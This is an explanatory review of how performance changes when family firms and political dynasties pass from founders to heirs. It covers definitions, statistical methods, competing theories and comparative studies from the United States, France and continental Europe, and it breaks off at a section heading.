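# Founders and heirs: how performance changes when family firms and political dynasties pass to the next generation

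## What is compared when founders are set against heirs

A family firm is a company that one family controls, and a political dynasty is a family that puts more than one member into office. Both are common. *What is a Family Firm and Why Does It Matter?* (Bennedsen, Lu and Mehrotra, 2025) reports that families control about 54% of the world's listed companies. *Like Father, Like Son?* (George, 2019) reports that nearly half of all democracies have elected more than one head of state from the same family.

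Many studies of companies find that relatives who take over from the founder do worse, on average, than the founder did or than a manager from outside the family would have. Several studies of politicians find a similar gap.

Not everyone accepts that heirs generally perform worse. In *Should family members be in charge of family businesses?*, Skorodziyevskiy, Chandler and colleagues (2024) reviewed 175 studies and concluded that a chief executive from the family is the best choice "sometimes". In *Underperformance in Family Successions*, Kustec, Ostergaard and Sasson (2025) examined about 2,400 successions in Norway and found that relatives who came from jobs elsewhere did as well as hired managers. Relatives already working at the firm accounted for the whole gap in performance between family successors and hired managers. Researchers writing in BusinessWorld report that political dynasties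 in the Philippines do not cause more poverty, although poor areas tend to have dynastic leaders. Some of this disagreement is about the facts, but a good deal of it arises because people compare different things.

### Three comparisons

A founder is the person who built the firm, or the first in a family to hold the office. An heir is a relative by blood, marriage or adoption who takes over. A hired successor is a chief executive from outside the controlling family, also called "unrelated" or "professional" in the studies. A hand-off is any transfer of control from one holder to the next.

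Suppose a founder earned 12% a year on her firm's assets, and her son takes over and earns 8%. A hired successor would have earned 9%, and the typical non-family firm earns 7%. It would then be true that the firm still outperforms the typical non-family firm under the son, that he does worse than a hired manager would have, and that the firm's profitability fell by a third when the founder left.

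The drop from 12% to 8% compares the heir with the founder, and only this comparison measures how performance changes at the hand-off. The one-point gap between the son and the hired manager measures what is lost by choosing a relative. It doesn't measure the effect of losing the founder, because she has gone in either case. If the son and the hired manager had both earned 2%, the gap would be zero even though returns had collapsed. Comparing family firms with all other firms addresses whether family involvement raises or lowers a company's value, which an investor might want to know. The family group in that comparison usually includes both founders and heirs, so excellent results under founders can hide poor results under heirs.

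Many changes of chief executive in the data do not involve a founder. In *Inside the Family Firm*, Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006) studied Danish companies and classed a new chief executive as "family" if official records showed a tie of blood or marriage to the departing one, who might already be an heir. Kustec and colleagues extend the category to the outgoing chief executive's cousins, nephews, children-in-law, parents and grandparents. An "heir" in such data is usually a son, but can be older than the person he or she replaces.

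### What makes a firm a family firm

*How do family ownership, control and management affect firm value?* (Villalonga and Amit, 2005) distinguishes three things that the phrase "family firm" combines. Ownership is the family's share of the equity. Control is its share of the votes, which can be much larger, for instance when the family holds shares with extra votes or owns the firm through a chain of other companies. Management means that a family member runs the business.

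The three do not always occur together. In 1994 Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, owned 14.8% of one class of shares in the Washington Post but let Donald Graham, of the controlling family, vote them at his discretion. Villalonga and Amit therefore count those shares in the Graham family's votes but not in its ownership. Over more than 70 years, the Suzuki family owned less than 1% of the Japanese carmaker on average but still controlled it. Bill Gates was Microsoft's largest individual shareholder and its chief executive, so many studies would class Microsoft under him as a family firm, but none of his children had any part in it and he never planned a family succession. Bennedsen, Lu and Mehrotra, who give the Suzuki and Microsoft examples, would call Microsoft a founder-controlled firm.

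When the owner is also the manager, shareholders have less reason to worry about a hired executive serving himself. But a family with more votes than shares can take benefits at the expense of small shareholders. Even when a founder and an heir hold the same shares and votes, the firm's results may differ because of who is managing it.

Villalonga and Amit tested how much the measured difference between family firms and other firms depends on the definition of a family firm. They took 508 large American companies from the Fortune 500 list between 1994 and 2000 and compared the two groups on Tobin's q, a firm's market value divided by the value of its assets, which averaged about 2 in the sample. They kept the companies and statistical controls the same and changed only the definition.

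| Rule for calling a company a family firm | Share of sample | Difference in Tobin's q |
|---|---|---|
| The founder or a relative is an officer, a director or an owner of at least 5% | 37% | +0.23 |
| The family is the largest shareholder | 19% | +0.32 |
| The family has the most votes, an officer and a director | 14% | +0.33 |
| A relative from the second or a later generation is an officer, a director or an owner of at least 5% | 19% | −0.13 |
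| The family has the most votes (at least 20%), an officer and a director, and is in its second or a later generation | 7% | −0.28 |

The +0.33 and the −0.13 are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the exact range is unreliable. The change of sign is still informative. It appears when the definition of a family firm requires a later generation, which removes companies like Microsoft from the family group.

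Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a family firm. Bennedsen, Lu and Mehrotra surveyed 122 empirical papers and found nearly thirty definitions. More than a third of the definitions rested on ownership alone, with thresholds ranging from a single share to over half the shares, and fewer than one paper in ten required a succession within the family, actual or intended. In Denmark, they report, more than 95% of companies count as family firms if one person or family must own over half the shares. Requiring a role in top management cuts the figure to 77%, requiring at least two active family members cuts it to 50%, and requiring two generations cuts it to well under 25%. Kosmidou (2020) pooled earlier studies in *A meta-analytic examination of the relationship between family firm generational involvement and performance* and likewise found that results vary in both strength and direction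 with the definition.

Even deciding who founded a firm takes some judgement. The Ochs-Sulzberger family can be said to have started the New York Times, but it did so by buying a bankrupt newspaper. Paul Fireman became known as Reebok's founder after he acquired the American distribution rights to a British company's shoes. Villalonga and Amit look for the person responsible for the firm's early growth. They accept a name only if at least two public sources give it and no source they know of names someone else.

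### What makes a family a dynasty

Van Coppenolle and Smith (2022), in *Dynasties in Historical Political Economy*, define a dynasty of elected politicians as a family with two or more members who have served in national office. They count as dynastic only the junior members, who already had a relative in parliament when they first entered it. Researchers can widen the definition to include local or appointed offices, or narrow it to parents and children. In some dynasties, called "horizontal", relatives hold different offices at the same time, so no one has inherited an office yet.

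Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder (2009), in *Political Dynasties*, use a similar rule for the United States Congress, where a "dynastic legislator" is one who had a relative there earlier. About 8.7% of members between 1789 and 1996 qualify. The relative need not have held the same seat or left it recently, so this definition is looser than succession in a company. Politicians also don't own their offices, so their relatives have to win votes, whereas a founder with enough shares can install a daughter as chief executive.

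In politics, the counterpart of the hired successor is a politician with no family predecessor in office. George also studies founders, who may govern differently because they hope a child will follow them. If they do, their record partly reflects the expected succession, which makes it an awkward baseline for judging the heir.

### What the studies measure

Tobin's q measures how investors value a firm. It needs a share price, so it covers only listed companies, and it can change on expectations alone, before a new chief executive has done anything.

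Operating return on assets is operating profit divided by total assets. It works for private companies too. The Danish researchers used it partly because Danish law makes firms disclose their assets and profits but not their sales. If a family quietly diverts money from its firm, the firm will look less profitable than it is.

Survival can mean that the company avoids bankruptcy, or that the family stays in charge of it. A healthy business that the family sells survives in the first sense but not the second. In about 30% of changes of chief executive in Norwegian family firms, the family's stake also fell below the roughly one-third needed to block major decisions, usually because the family had sold the business. Kustec and colleagues exclude those firms, since a sale would otherwise look like the appointment of a hired successor.

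In politics, the rough equivalent of profit is the public goods a politician delivers. George looks at the services available in Indian villages and the share of local development projects that a legislator completes, as well as household wealth.

Profit, Tobin's q and public goods measure performance, while whether a family keeps control of its firm or stays in office measures power. One can change without the other. Dal Bó and colleagues study whether holding office for longer makes a relative more likely to hold office later. That is a question about power, and its answer doesn't show how well the relative governs. According to George, heirs can keep winning seats even while they perform worse in office.

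### Why a plain average misleads

Firms don't choose successors at random, so a plain average of performance can mislead. Villalonga and Amit cite William Clay Ford Jr. at Ford and James Houghton at Corning as members of the founding families who returned after hired chief executives had failed. In a plain average, the trouble they came in to fix counts against them. The average can also overstate an outsider's contribution. If firms with improving prospects tend to hire from outside, the hired successor gets credit for those prospects, even when the heir was just as able.

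Studies of succession include only founders whose firms survived long enough to be passed on. Some of those firms survived partly through luck, and there is no particular reason to expect the heirs to be as lucky.

The timing of a succession also complicates the comparison. A founder may retire after a record year, when the product that made the company is becoming outdated, or in the middle of a crisis. Profits tend to fall after a record year whoever is in charge. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in politics, where the Philippine researchers list three possible explanations for the link between dynasties and poverty: poverty leads to dynasties, dynasties lead to poverty, or something else, such as slow growth, leads to both.

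Comparing changes in performance instead of levels partly solves this problem. Kustec and colleagues follow each firm from five years before a succession to five years after. From its change in performance, they subtract the change over the same years in family firms whose successions came later. This removes fixed differences between firms and shocks that affect all of them. It doesn't remove the bias that arises when a firm's reason for choosing an heir also affects its later performance.

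Researchers try to deal with this problem by using an instrumental variable, a near-random factor that shifts who succeeds but affects the firm in no other way. The Danish study uses the sex of the departing chief executive's first child. Suppose such a factor raises the share of firms that choose an heir from 30% to 50%, and firms exposed to it earn one percentage point less on average. Only a fifth of those firms changed their choice, so the implied effect of choosing an heir is a drop of 1 ÷ 0.20, or five points. The calculation is invalid if the factor affects profits by some other route. The estimate also applies only to firms whose choice the factor could change, which excludes a family that would have appointed the son regardless.

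A regression discontinuity uses a cut-off in place of a chance event, and in elections the cut-off is the vote needed to win. Places where an heir just won should resemble places where an heir just lost, so the winner probably caused any later difference between them. A weakness of this method is that the estimate comes from close races. An heir who barely wins despite a famous name may be weaker than the typical heir, and George makes a separate adjustment for this.

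Used this way, both methods compare an heir with someone else who might have taken the job. They are good for estimating the effect of choosing a relative, but much less useful for estimating the effect of losing the founder. For the second, researchers need the timing of the predecessor's departure to be close to random, so they usually study deaths.

### What could explain a gap

Economists of family firms most often attribute the drop in performance under heirs to selection, because one family contains fewer able managers than the whole market does. *Hereditary Democracy* makes the same complaint about the pool of political talent. Heirs may also be less motivated than people who had to earn the position. Some of the founder's knowledge may be tacit, consisting of know-how and relationships that the founder cannot fully write down or hand over. Inherited votes, from shareholders or loyal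 constituents, may protect a weak heir from removal. Part of the drop may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a less extreme one.

These three explanations for a decline after the founder would show up differently in the data. Choosing from a small pool of relatives should lower performance under heirs but not under hired successors. Losing the founder's knowledge should lower it under both, and perhaps more under an outsider, since Norwegian sons promoted from within had already spent an average of nearly ten years in the firm. Regression to the mean would lower results after an exceptional founder even if the successor were just as able.

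*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists ageing and death among the past sources of instability in institutions. A persistent AI agent, one that keeps its goals, knowledge and position over time, would need no heir. Whether it would therefore avoid the losses seen in firms and dynasties depends on which of these explanations is right.

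## Theories of why heirs might do worse

Luck, talent, effort and knowledge may all contribute to the drop in performance at a single company. But these explanations lead to different predictions about, for example, whether a founder's sudden death should do more damage than a planned retirement.

### Regression to the mean

Founders whose companies survive to a second generation have probably been luckier than most, so their results would tend to decline even if they never retired. A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a company's performance is the sum of its manager's talent and luck, which are unrelated and each account for half of the variation between companies. All three are measured in standard deviations of performance above the average. If performance follows a bell curve, only about one manager in 740 achieves a performance of 3 or more.

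A founder has a result of 3. Talent accounts for half of the variation in results, so the best estimate of his talent is half of 3, or 1.5, and the other 1.5 was probably luck. The best prediction is that his luck will be average in the next period, so his expected result is 1.5.

Now suppose his son takes over. Talent runs in families, but imperfectly. If the correlation between parents' and children's talent is 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the son's expected talent is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. Performance would then be expected to fall by 2.4 points, from 3 to 0.6, but 1.5 points of that fall would be expected even if the father stayed in charge.

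These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how much of a typical founder's record is luck. If luck accounted for only a quarter of the variation, the expected fall would be 2.1 points, of which 0.75 would occur even without a hand-off. The correlation is also an educated guess. In *Dynastic Management*, Caselli and Gennaioli (2003) use 0.4 because studies of IQ give roughly that figure, and note that research on income gives a similar one. They think it plausible that families pass on managerial talent and IQ in similar ways, though they don't equate the two.

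Luck here means only what does not carry over to the next period. A valuable patent doesn't count, even though the founder may have been lucky to get it, because the company still owns it after he leaves and his heir benefits from it.

If regression to the mean explains the drop, performance should also fall under hired successors and under equally successful founders who stay. Companies that did unusually badly under the founder should improve. Regression to the mean gives no reason for heirs to do worse than hired successors, but it could still create a gap in the data if families tended to promote relatives after good years and hire outsiders after bad ones. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore compare companies with others that had been about equally profitable before the succession.

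### Choosing from a small pool

The son in the example is probably less talented than his father, but he may still be the best choice, depending on who else is available. Suppose the company could identify the best of ten outsiders drawn at random from all managers. That person's expected talent would be about 1.1. Of the 2.4-point fall, 1.5 points would then be due to luck, 0.4 to losing the founder and 0.5 to choosing the son over the outsider. The best of a hundred outsiders would have an expected talent of about 1.8, which is more than the founder's.

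A family can narrow the gap by choosing among several children. If the founder has two and appoints the more talented one, the heir's expected talent rises from 0.6 to nearly 1.0, close to that of the best of the ten outsiders. (This assumes the two have nothing in common beyond their father's talent. Real siblings are more alike, so a second child adds less.) Small-pool selection therefore predicts that heirs from larger families will do better, and that eldest sons who inherit by custom will do worse than heirs chosen on merit.

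If heirs do worse because they face too little competition for the job, the damage should come mainly from the less able heirs. In *Inherited Control and Firm Performance*, Pérez-González (2006) found that companies did worse after appointing a relative than after appointing an unrelated chief executive, and that the gap was pronounced when the relative had not attended a selective college. He concluded that nepotism harms performance by limiting that competition.

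Founders presumably know something of their children's limits, so the theory also has to explain why so many founders appoint them anyway. *Family Firms* (Burkart, Panunzi and Shleifer, 2003) offers an explanation that depends on the law. In its model, a founder owns a whole company but is no longer the best person to manage it. He can leave the job to his heir or give it to a hired successor, and he decides how many of his shares to sell on the stock market. Burkart and colleagues assume that the hired successor is the better manager, even after subtracting what he could earn elsewhere.

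The drawback of hiring an outside manager is that whoever runs a company can divert some of its revenue to himself, for example through an inflated salary or deals with another business he owns. The law limits this. The founder can prevent more of it by watching the manager, but that takes time and money, and he has a reason to do it only if he keeps a substantial stake. The founder also enjoys seeing his child run the company that bears the family name. Economists call this enjoyment "amenity potential", and it doesn't reduce the company's profits.

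Suppose the company would earn 100 under the hired successor, who could earn 10 elsewhere, and 80 under the heir. The founder values having his heir in charge at 5, so keeping the company in the family is worth 85 to him. The quality of the law doesn't change this figure. A family that diverts money gains nothing overall, since investors expect the diversion and pay less for their shares.

Hiring a manager is worth 90 to the founder, minus the cost of monitoring. Suppose it costs 1 to stop the manager from diverting 10, and 4 to stop the manager from diverting 20.

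- If the law limits diversion to 10% of revenue, the manager can take only 10, which is what the founder would have had to pay him anyway. The founder hires him, sells all the shares and doesn't bother to watch him.
- If the limit is 20%, the founder still hires him, but keeps a fifth of the shares and spends 1 on supervision. That leaves 89.
- If the limit is above about 32%, supervision costs more than 5. The founder is better off appointing the heir, although the company will earn 20 less.

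The law doesn't affect the founder's choice if he wants his heir in charge strongly enough or if the heir is bad enough at the job. If the founder valued having his heir in charge at more than 10, he would appoint the heir under any legal system. If the heir could earn less than 20, the founder would hire someone even with no legal protection.

Patterns of ownership fit the model reasonably well. Burkart and colleagues cite a survey of the largest companies in 27 wealthy economies, in which 34% of companies had no controlling shareholder where the law protected investors well, compared with 16% where it protected them poorly. But the model isn't evidence that heirs are worse managers, because Burkart and colleagues assume they are. It explains how a founder can have sensible reasons for knowingly choosing the weaker manager. It also implies that weak heirs should be more common where the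 law protects investors poorly. Where the law protects them well, an heir who gets the job should either be nearly as good as an outsider or have a parent who cares a great deal about keeping the company in the family.

Caselli and Gennaioli extend the argument from one company to a whole economy. In their model, each person lives for one period and has one child, and some people inherit companies. One person in ten has managerial talent and the rest have none. A talented manager produces a third more than an untalented one from the same capital and labour. Given a correlation of 0.4 between the talent of parents and children, a talented parent has a talented child 46% of the time, and an untalented parent only 6% of the time. The heirs of talented founders therefore do worse on average because more than half of them lack talent, while the rest are as good as their parents.

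An untalented heir would often gain by selling the firm to someone who could run it better. But the buyer usually has to borrow the money, and lenders hold back if the courts can't make borrowers repay. Such courts also can't stop a hired manager from stealing the profits, so the heir keeps the firm and runs it.

In Caselli and Gennaioli's simulations, productivity was 40% lower in the economy with the worst courts than in the one with the best, because untalented heirs kept their firms. Once courts could seize about half of a defaulter's resources, all the untalented heirs sold their firms and the loss disappeared. The loss was also smaller when children resembled their parents more closely.

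The 40% is a rough figure. In an earlier draft of *Dynastic Management*, Caselli and Gennaioli (2002) put the loss at 20%. In the later version they chose the talent gap to match Pérez-González's earlier finding that return on assets at American companies fell by about a fifth after relatives took over. They therefore assume that heirs perform worse, and they attribute all of that fall to untalented heirs. If some of it came from founders' luck running out, or from knowledge that founders took with them, the talent gap would be narrower and the estimated damage to an economy with bad courts would be smaller.

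### Inherited wealth and weaker effort

Even a talented heir may work less hard than a founder who began with nothing. The industrialist Andrew Carnegie wrote in 1891 that a parent who leaves a son enormous wealth "generally deadens the talents and energies of the son" (quoted in IZA World of Labor's *Inheritance, bequests, and labor supply*). Economists call this idea the Carnegie conjecture.

In *The Carnegie Conjecture*, Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen (1993) used American tax records to test whether large inheritances lead people to stop working. They matched estate tax returns with the heirs' income tax returns from before and after the inheritance. Among single people who inherited $150,000 or more in 1982 dollars, 18.2% had left the labour force within two to three years, compared with 4.6% of those who inherited $25,000 or less. The difference was much smaller for couples in which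 both partners worked. After a large inheritance, 30.9% of these couples became single-earner households, compared with 26.2% after a small one.

Later work supports a milder version of the conjecture. Bø, Halvorsen and Thoresen (2019), in *Heterogeneity of the Carnegie Effect*, used records for the entire Norwegian population and found that people who received large inheritances worked significantly less afterwards. But people who keep working barely reduce their hours. According to IZA World of Labor, a typical American estimate is that a man who inherits $125,000 works 14 hours less per year. Inheritance can also lead people to work more, because some use the money to start a business. An inheritance of $100,000 in 1982 dollars raised the chance of moving into self-employment by 3.3 percentage points.

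Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because a parent may leave more to a child who earns little, and a child may stop work to care for a dying parent and then inherit. People also adjust in advance. Those who would later inherit the most were already less likely to be working, and an unexpected inheritance raised the chance of early retirement by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for an expected one. An heir who has known since childhood that he will inherit a company has had a long time to adjust, so comparing his effort just before and just after he inherits could miss most of the effect.

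More importantly, these studies look at whether people work, which tells us little about how hard an heir works as chief executive. The heirs Carnegie worried about most may stop working rather than run the family company, which would leave keener heirs in charge.

Moral hazard is another reason heirs might make less effort. An heir whose family holds most of the votes can perform badly without losing his job, however much money he has. George includes a similar idea in his model of politics, where children inherit loyal voters as well as ability. In companies, moral hazard explains why heirs might do worse than hired successors more easily than why they might do worse than founders, since the founder usually held the same votes and was just as hard to remove. The founder may have worked hard for other reasons, such as pride in what he had built, which an heir doesn't gain by inheriting the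 votes.

If heirs do worse because of inherited wealth, the richest heirs should do worst, even those whom shareholders could easily dismiss. The same heir should do better once he can lose the job if the cause is instead moral hazard.

Effort is also difficult to tell apart from talent. A young person who expects to inherit a company may see little point in studying, and will then appear in the data as an heir with a weak education. Pérez-González's finding about selective colleges is as consistent with low effort as with low ability. Caselli and Gennaioli acknowledge this problem and mention the Carnegie effect as a reason the true correlation between the talents of parents and children might be lower than 0.4.

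### Knowledge that leaves with the founder

A founder may know which customers pay late, which supplier will deliver in a shortage and which of his engineers to believe, without having written any of it down. He may also have personal relationships, such as with a banker who lends on his word or an official who takes his calls. A successor who works beside him for long enough can pick up some of this tacit knowledge, but the personal trust may not pass to anyone.

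If lost knowledge causes the drop in performance, the drop should occur with every kind of successor and be worst when the founder dies suddenly, with no time to teach anyone. It should also shrink as the successor learns the business. If the drop occurs because the founder's good luck ran out, it should be no smaller after an orderly retirement, and the successor's experience should not reduce it.

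Children who grow up around a business may already have some of this knowledge when they take over. Hvide and Oyer (2018), in *Dinner Table Human Capital and Entrepreneurship*, studied Norwegian entrepreneurs and found that most of the men started companies in their father's industry or a closely related one. Those who chose their father's industry tended to outperform other entrepreneurs in it. Hvide and Oyer try to separate what a son learns in childhood from the benefit of his father's later introductions to people in the industry, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Finding the Roots of Entrepreneurship at the Dinner Table* (2018). The distinction matters for successions because an heir whose father has died still has the knowledge but gets no more introductions.

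These sons are only loosely comparable to heirs, because they founded their own companies and their fathers had often been employees. They may have learned how an industry works, which is less than knowing how a particular company works. Hvide and Oyer also found that entrepreneurs with higher IQs were less likely to follow their fathers into the same industry. If that holds within business families, the child who takes over may know the business better than his siblings but be less able than those who left.

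### Advantages an heir might have

Knowledge of the company is one of several arguments for heirs. Bennedsen and colleagues found large losses under family successors, but they consider the theory ambiguous and list several older arguments in heirs' favour. Relatives get rewards beyond their pay when the company succeeds. Employees, lenders and other people the company depends on may trust heirs more, and heirs may plan further ahead than a hired manager would. Bennedsen and colleagues also cite two disadvantages of heirs, the conflict between the interests of the family and those of the business, and the small pool of candidates.

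A child may also be easier to rely on. Caselli and Gennaioli describe a model by the economist Chami in which affection, trust and the prospect of inheriting give a son more reason than an outside employee to serve the company honestly. In the numerical example above, the founder chooses the heir when the law is weak because the heir can be trusted without paying for supervision.

A family's name and connections can be valuable too. Burkart and colleagues mention Italy's Agnelli family, which stayed close to the government, sometimes had relatives in the cabinet and secured public money for the carmaker Fiat. An outsider would weaken that advantage. But they point out that if reputation were the main reason for family control, family companies should be worth more than professionally run ones, other things being equal, and they don't think the evidence supports this.

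Caselli and Gennaioli are sceptical of the kinder explanations. They argue that family attachment and knowledge of the company exist everywhere, so neither can explain why heirs run so many more companies in poor countries. That may explain little about how well heirs manage, even if it is right about how common they are. Their other objection, from the 2002 draft, is more relevant to performance. If an heir's talent is below some level, it is better to hand over to someone else, however well the heir knows the company. In the earlier calculation, the son's expected talent was 0.5 below that of the best of ten outsiders. His knowledge, trust and patience would have to make up for at least that difference for him to be the better choice.

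Long horizons also make low profits harder to interpret. When an heir builds a factory that will pay off in fifteen years, the company's assets grow immediately, which lowers its return on assets until the factory earns money. If long horizons explain heirs' lower returns, heirs should invest more than hired successors, their profits should recover, and their companies should fail less often.

### What each explanation predicts

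The table shows what the data should look like if each explanation were the only one at work.

| Explanation | After a successful founder, do results also fall under a hired successor? | Heir compared with hired successor | When the heir's results should be worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | Yes, and also if the founder stays | No difference | After exceptional results under the founder |
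| Small-pool selection | Little or not at all | Worse | When the family has few candidates or chooses by birth order |
| Inherited wealth | No | Worse | When the heir is very rich, even if shareholders can dismiss him |
| Moral hazard | No | Worse | When nobody can remove the heir |
| Lost tacit knowledge | Yes, perhaps by more | Better, if the heir grew up with the business or trained in it | After a sudden departure, with recovery as the heir learns |
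| Patience, trust and knowledge of the company | Yes, if the successor lacks these advantages | As good or better in the long run | Early on, while investments have yet to pay off |

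## Comparisons of companies run by founders, heirs and hired managers

In the 1990s, investors valued large American companies much more highly under their founders than under heirs. Villalonga and Amit sorted the family companies in their Fortune 500 sample by who was chief executive and who was chairman. The table shows the average Tobin's q for each combination. A company-year is one company in one year, so a company that stayed in the sample from 1994 to 2000 counts seven times.

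| Chief executive | Chairman | Average Tobin's q | Company-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Founder | 3.12 | 215 |
| Hired | Founder | 2.81 | 73 |
| Heir | Founder | 1.61 | 10 |
| Heir | Heir | 1.74 | 306 |
| Hired | Heir | 1.81 | 78 |
| Hired | Hired | 1.94 | 359 |
| No founding family involved | | 1.95 | 1,767 |

Compared with companies with no founding family, Tobin's q was 1.16 higher when a founder was chief executive, 0.23 (about 12%) lower when an heir was, and about the same when the chief executive was hired. The premium for founders is unlikely to be due to chance, but the discount for heirs is only borderline statistically significant.

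Founders seem to have added nearly as much value when they served as chairman and a hired manager ran the business as when they ran it themselves. Villalonga and Amit suggest that a founder can be a visionary or a gifted scientist without being a good manager. The result also fits the idea that companies suffer when they lose the founder's knowledge, since a founder who stays on as chairman can still share it. But the result is based on only 73 company-years, and founders may be more willing to step aside when the company is thriving.

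The discount for heirs came entirely from the second generation. Compared with companies that had no founding family, q was 0.38 lower when the chief executive belonged to the second generation, 0.02 higher in the third and 0.12 higher in the fourth or later. It was 1.54 lower under second-generation chief executives than under founders.

This pattern doesn't fit a steady decline from one generation to the next. It also doesn't fit regression to the mean very well, because that should bring an exceptional company back to the average, not below it. But the recovery may be misleading, because Villalonga and Amit did not follow the same families for three generations. A company with a grandson in charge in 1997 had not failed or been sold under his parents, and many of the companies that did worst under the second generation may have disappeared by then. The third generation would then look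 better even if no family had improved.

Some of the families held a larger share of the votes than of the stock, which should have made their heirs harder to remove. But average q was about the same under these heirs (1.75) as under the other heirs (1.72). This is evidence against moral hazard as the main problem, although a family without extra votes may still own enough shares to protect a weak heir.

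The period includes the stock market boom of the late 1990s, which could have inflated the value of young companies. Villalonga and Amit got similar results when they left out technology companies, and when they used return on assets instead of q.

It is harder to tell whether heirs cause the discount. Companies that investors already valued poorly were more likely to have an heir in charge whose family held extra votes, so part of the discount may have existed before the heir arrived. When Villalonga and Amit compared each company only with itself over time, the discount for heirs almost vanished. However, companies moved between the family and non-family groups only 21 times, so this test has little statistical power. When Villalonga and Amit tried to correct for how families choose who runs the company, the discount grew to 1.76 for heirs without extra votes and 3.09 for heirs with them.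 The second figure is hard to believe because it implies that companies with an average q of 1.75 would have reached almost 5 without the family, far above the average even for founders.

A high q means investors already think well of a company. In *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, Fahlenbrach (2009) found that they had still underestimated founders. Shares in American companies led by founders returned 8.3 percentage points a year more than comparable investments, and 4.4 points more after he controlled for other differences. Almost half of the extra return therefore reflected the kind of company that founders tend to run. The rest may partly reflect which founders keep their jobs, since founders who do badly are more likely to have left.

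### Heirs in France and continental Europe

Heirs did much better in France. *Performance and Behavior of Family Firms* (Sraer and Thesmar, 2006) covers about 420 listed French companies a year between 1994 and 2000. Founders ran 31% of them, heirs ran 24%, and hired chief executives ran the 16% that were family-owned but not run by a founder or heir. The remaining 29% were "widely held", with no controlling family.

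After adjusting for differences such as size, age, industry and debt, Sraer and Thesmar found that family companies had a higher return on assets than widely held companies. The advantage was 2.1 percentage points under founders, 2.2 points under heirs and 1.7 points under hired managers. These advantages are large compared with the average return of about 7%, but the differences among the three groups are too small to mean much.

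Sraer and Thesmar counted successful corporate raiders as founders if they owned and ran the company. A quarter of the widely held companies in their comparison had once belonged to the state, which might have made them easier to outperform, although the adjustments account for this.

French heirs look better than non-family managers when judged by profit, but not when judged by market value. Relative to their assets, companies run by heirs had about the same market value as widely held companies. Family companies paid out less of their profit as dividends, which might have put investors off. Sraer and Thesmar also suggest that investors may have misjudged these companies.

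*The Effect of Family Control on Firm Value and Performance* (Barontini and Caprio, 2005) covers 675 large listed companies in 11 countries of continental Europe from 1999 to 2001. Family companies whose founder was still alive had a Tobin's q about 12% higher than non-family companies and a return on assets 1.9 percentage points higher. Family companies with an heir as chief executive had a q 1.4% higher than non-family companies and a return on assets 1 percentage point higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

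The estimate for heirs is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a q about 11% lower than in non-family companies to one about 15% higher. The American discount of 12% is just outside that range and is itself uncertain, so the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest.

The results for heirs in continental Europe are largely an average of opposite results in France and Italy. Only 55 of the companies had an heir as chief executive, and 35 of those were French or Italian. No other country had more than four such companies. Heirs did better than non-family managers in France and worse in Italy, on both q and return on assets.

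In Barontini and Caprio's data, family companies performed best when the family supervised the business without running it. Where heirs sat on the board but someone else was chief executive, return on assets was 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points higher than in non-family companies, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Companies whose controlling family was absent from the board had no such advantage. Heirs can apparently help a company by overseeing its managers, even if they are not the best people to manage it themselves.

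Barontini and Caprio consider investor protection weaker in continental Europe than in the United States, so the model by Burkart and colleagues would predict more weak heirs there. Yet European heirs don't look worse than American ones. One possible reason, which Barontini and Caprio mention but don't test, is that poor protection also makes non-family companies less efficient, so European heirs are compared with weaker companies.

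American studies don't all agree either. Sraer and Thesmar cite a 2003 study by Anderson and Reeb of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It found that heirs' companies earned about 2 points more on their assets than widely held ones, the same advantage as in France. That study and Villalonga and Amit's reached opposite conclusions about large American companies in the same decade, so a difference between countries can't explain their disagreement.

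### How French heirs earned higher profits

Sraer and Thesmar found little sign that French heirs looked good only because families kept the best companies and let go of the rest. In the 30 cases where an heir took over during the study, the companies had been about as profitable as their industries beforehand. Their return on assets then fell by about 1 percentage point relative to the industry, the same drop as in the 21 cases where a hired manager took over. With so few cases, Sraer and Thesmar could easily have missed a real difference of 2 percentage points.

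The heirs' results also don't appear to be inflated by poor performers leaving the stock market and dropping out of the data. The heirs' companies that left had been about 3 points more profitable than those that stayed, so their departures, if anything, made heirs look worse than they were.

The heirs' advantage came mainly from wages, which were about 10% lower at their companies than at widely held ones. Sraer and Thesmar calculate that this alone would have raised return on assets by 2.7 percentage points, but other differences reduced the advantage to 2.2 points. Founders' advantage came mostly from higher output per worker.

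The wage gap was partly due to heirs' employees being less skilled. Among workforces with similar occupations, ages and experience, heirs' companies still paid about 4% less. Sraer and Thesmar suggest that their employees accepted lower pay in return for safer jobs. An heir who expects to run the company for decades can credibly promise not to lay people off in a bad year, while a hired manager may no longer be there when a bad year comes.

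Two findings support this explanation, but neither is conclusive. Employment at heirs' companies responded less to the ups and downs of their industry, but their sales were also steadier, so they may have had less reason to cut jobs. Heirs also kept their jobs for longer. About 10% of all chief executives left each year. Compared with chief executives of widely held companies, heirs were 7.7 percentage points less likely to leave in a given year, and hired managers in family companies were 3 points less likely. A long stay makes promises more credible, but heirs would also stay longer if families protected weak heirs from dismissal.

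The low wages make the heirs' profits harder to interpret as evidence of good management, because paying employees less increases the return to shareholders without the company producing more. Everyone may have gained if the employees got valuable job security in exchange, but otherwise profits rose at the employees' expense.

Sraer and Thesmar also considered whether heirs survive only in markets sheltered from competition. About 52% of heirs' companies were in the more competitive industries, compared with 32% of widely held companies, and the heirs' advantage was no smaller there. The measure of competition was crude, since it used only 14 broad industries and ignored companies not on the stock market.

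French companies run by heirs made poor acquisitions. In the three years after an acquisition, their shares returned 17% less than expected given their risk. The shortfall was 13% for companies run by founders, while family companies with hired managers did about as well as expected. Under a more cautious calculation, the heirs' shortfall was uncertain, but their companies still trailed those with hired managers by about 8% a year. Heirs may therefore have managed employees well but capital poorly. Founders made poor acquisitions too, however, so this weakness can't explain much of a decline from founder to heir.

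### Profits before and after a succession

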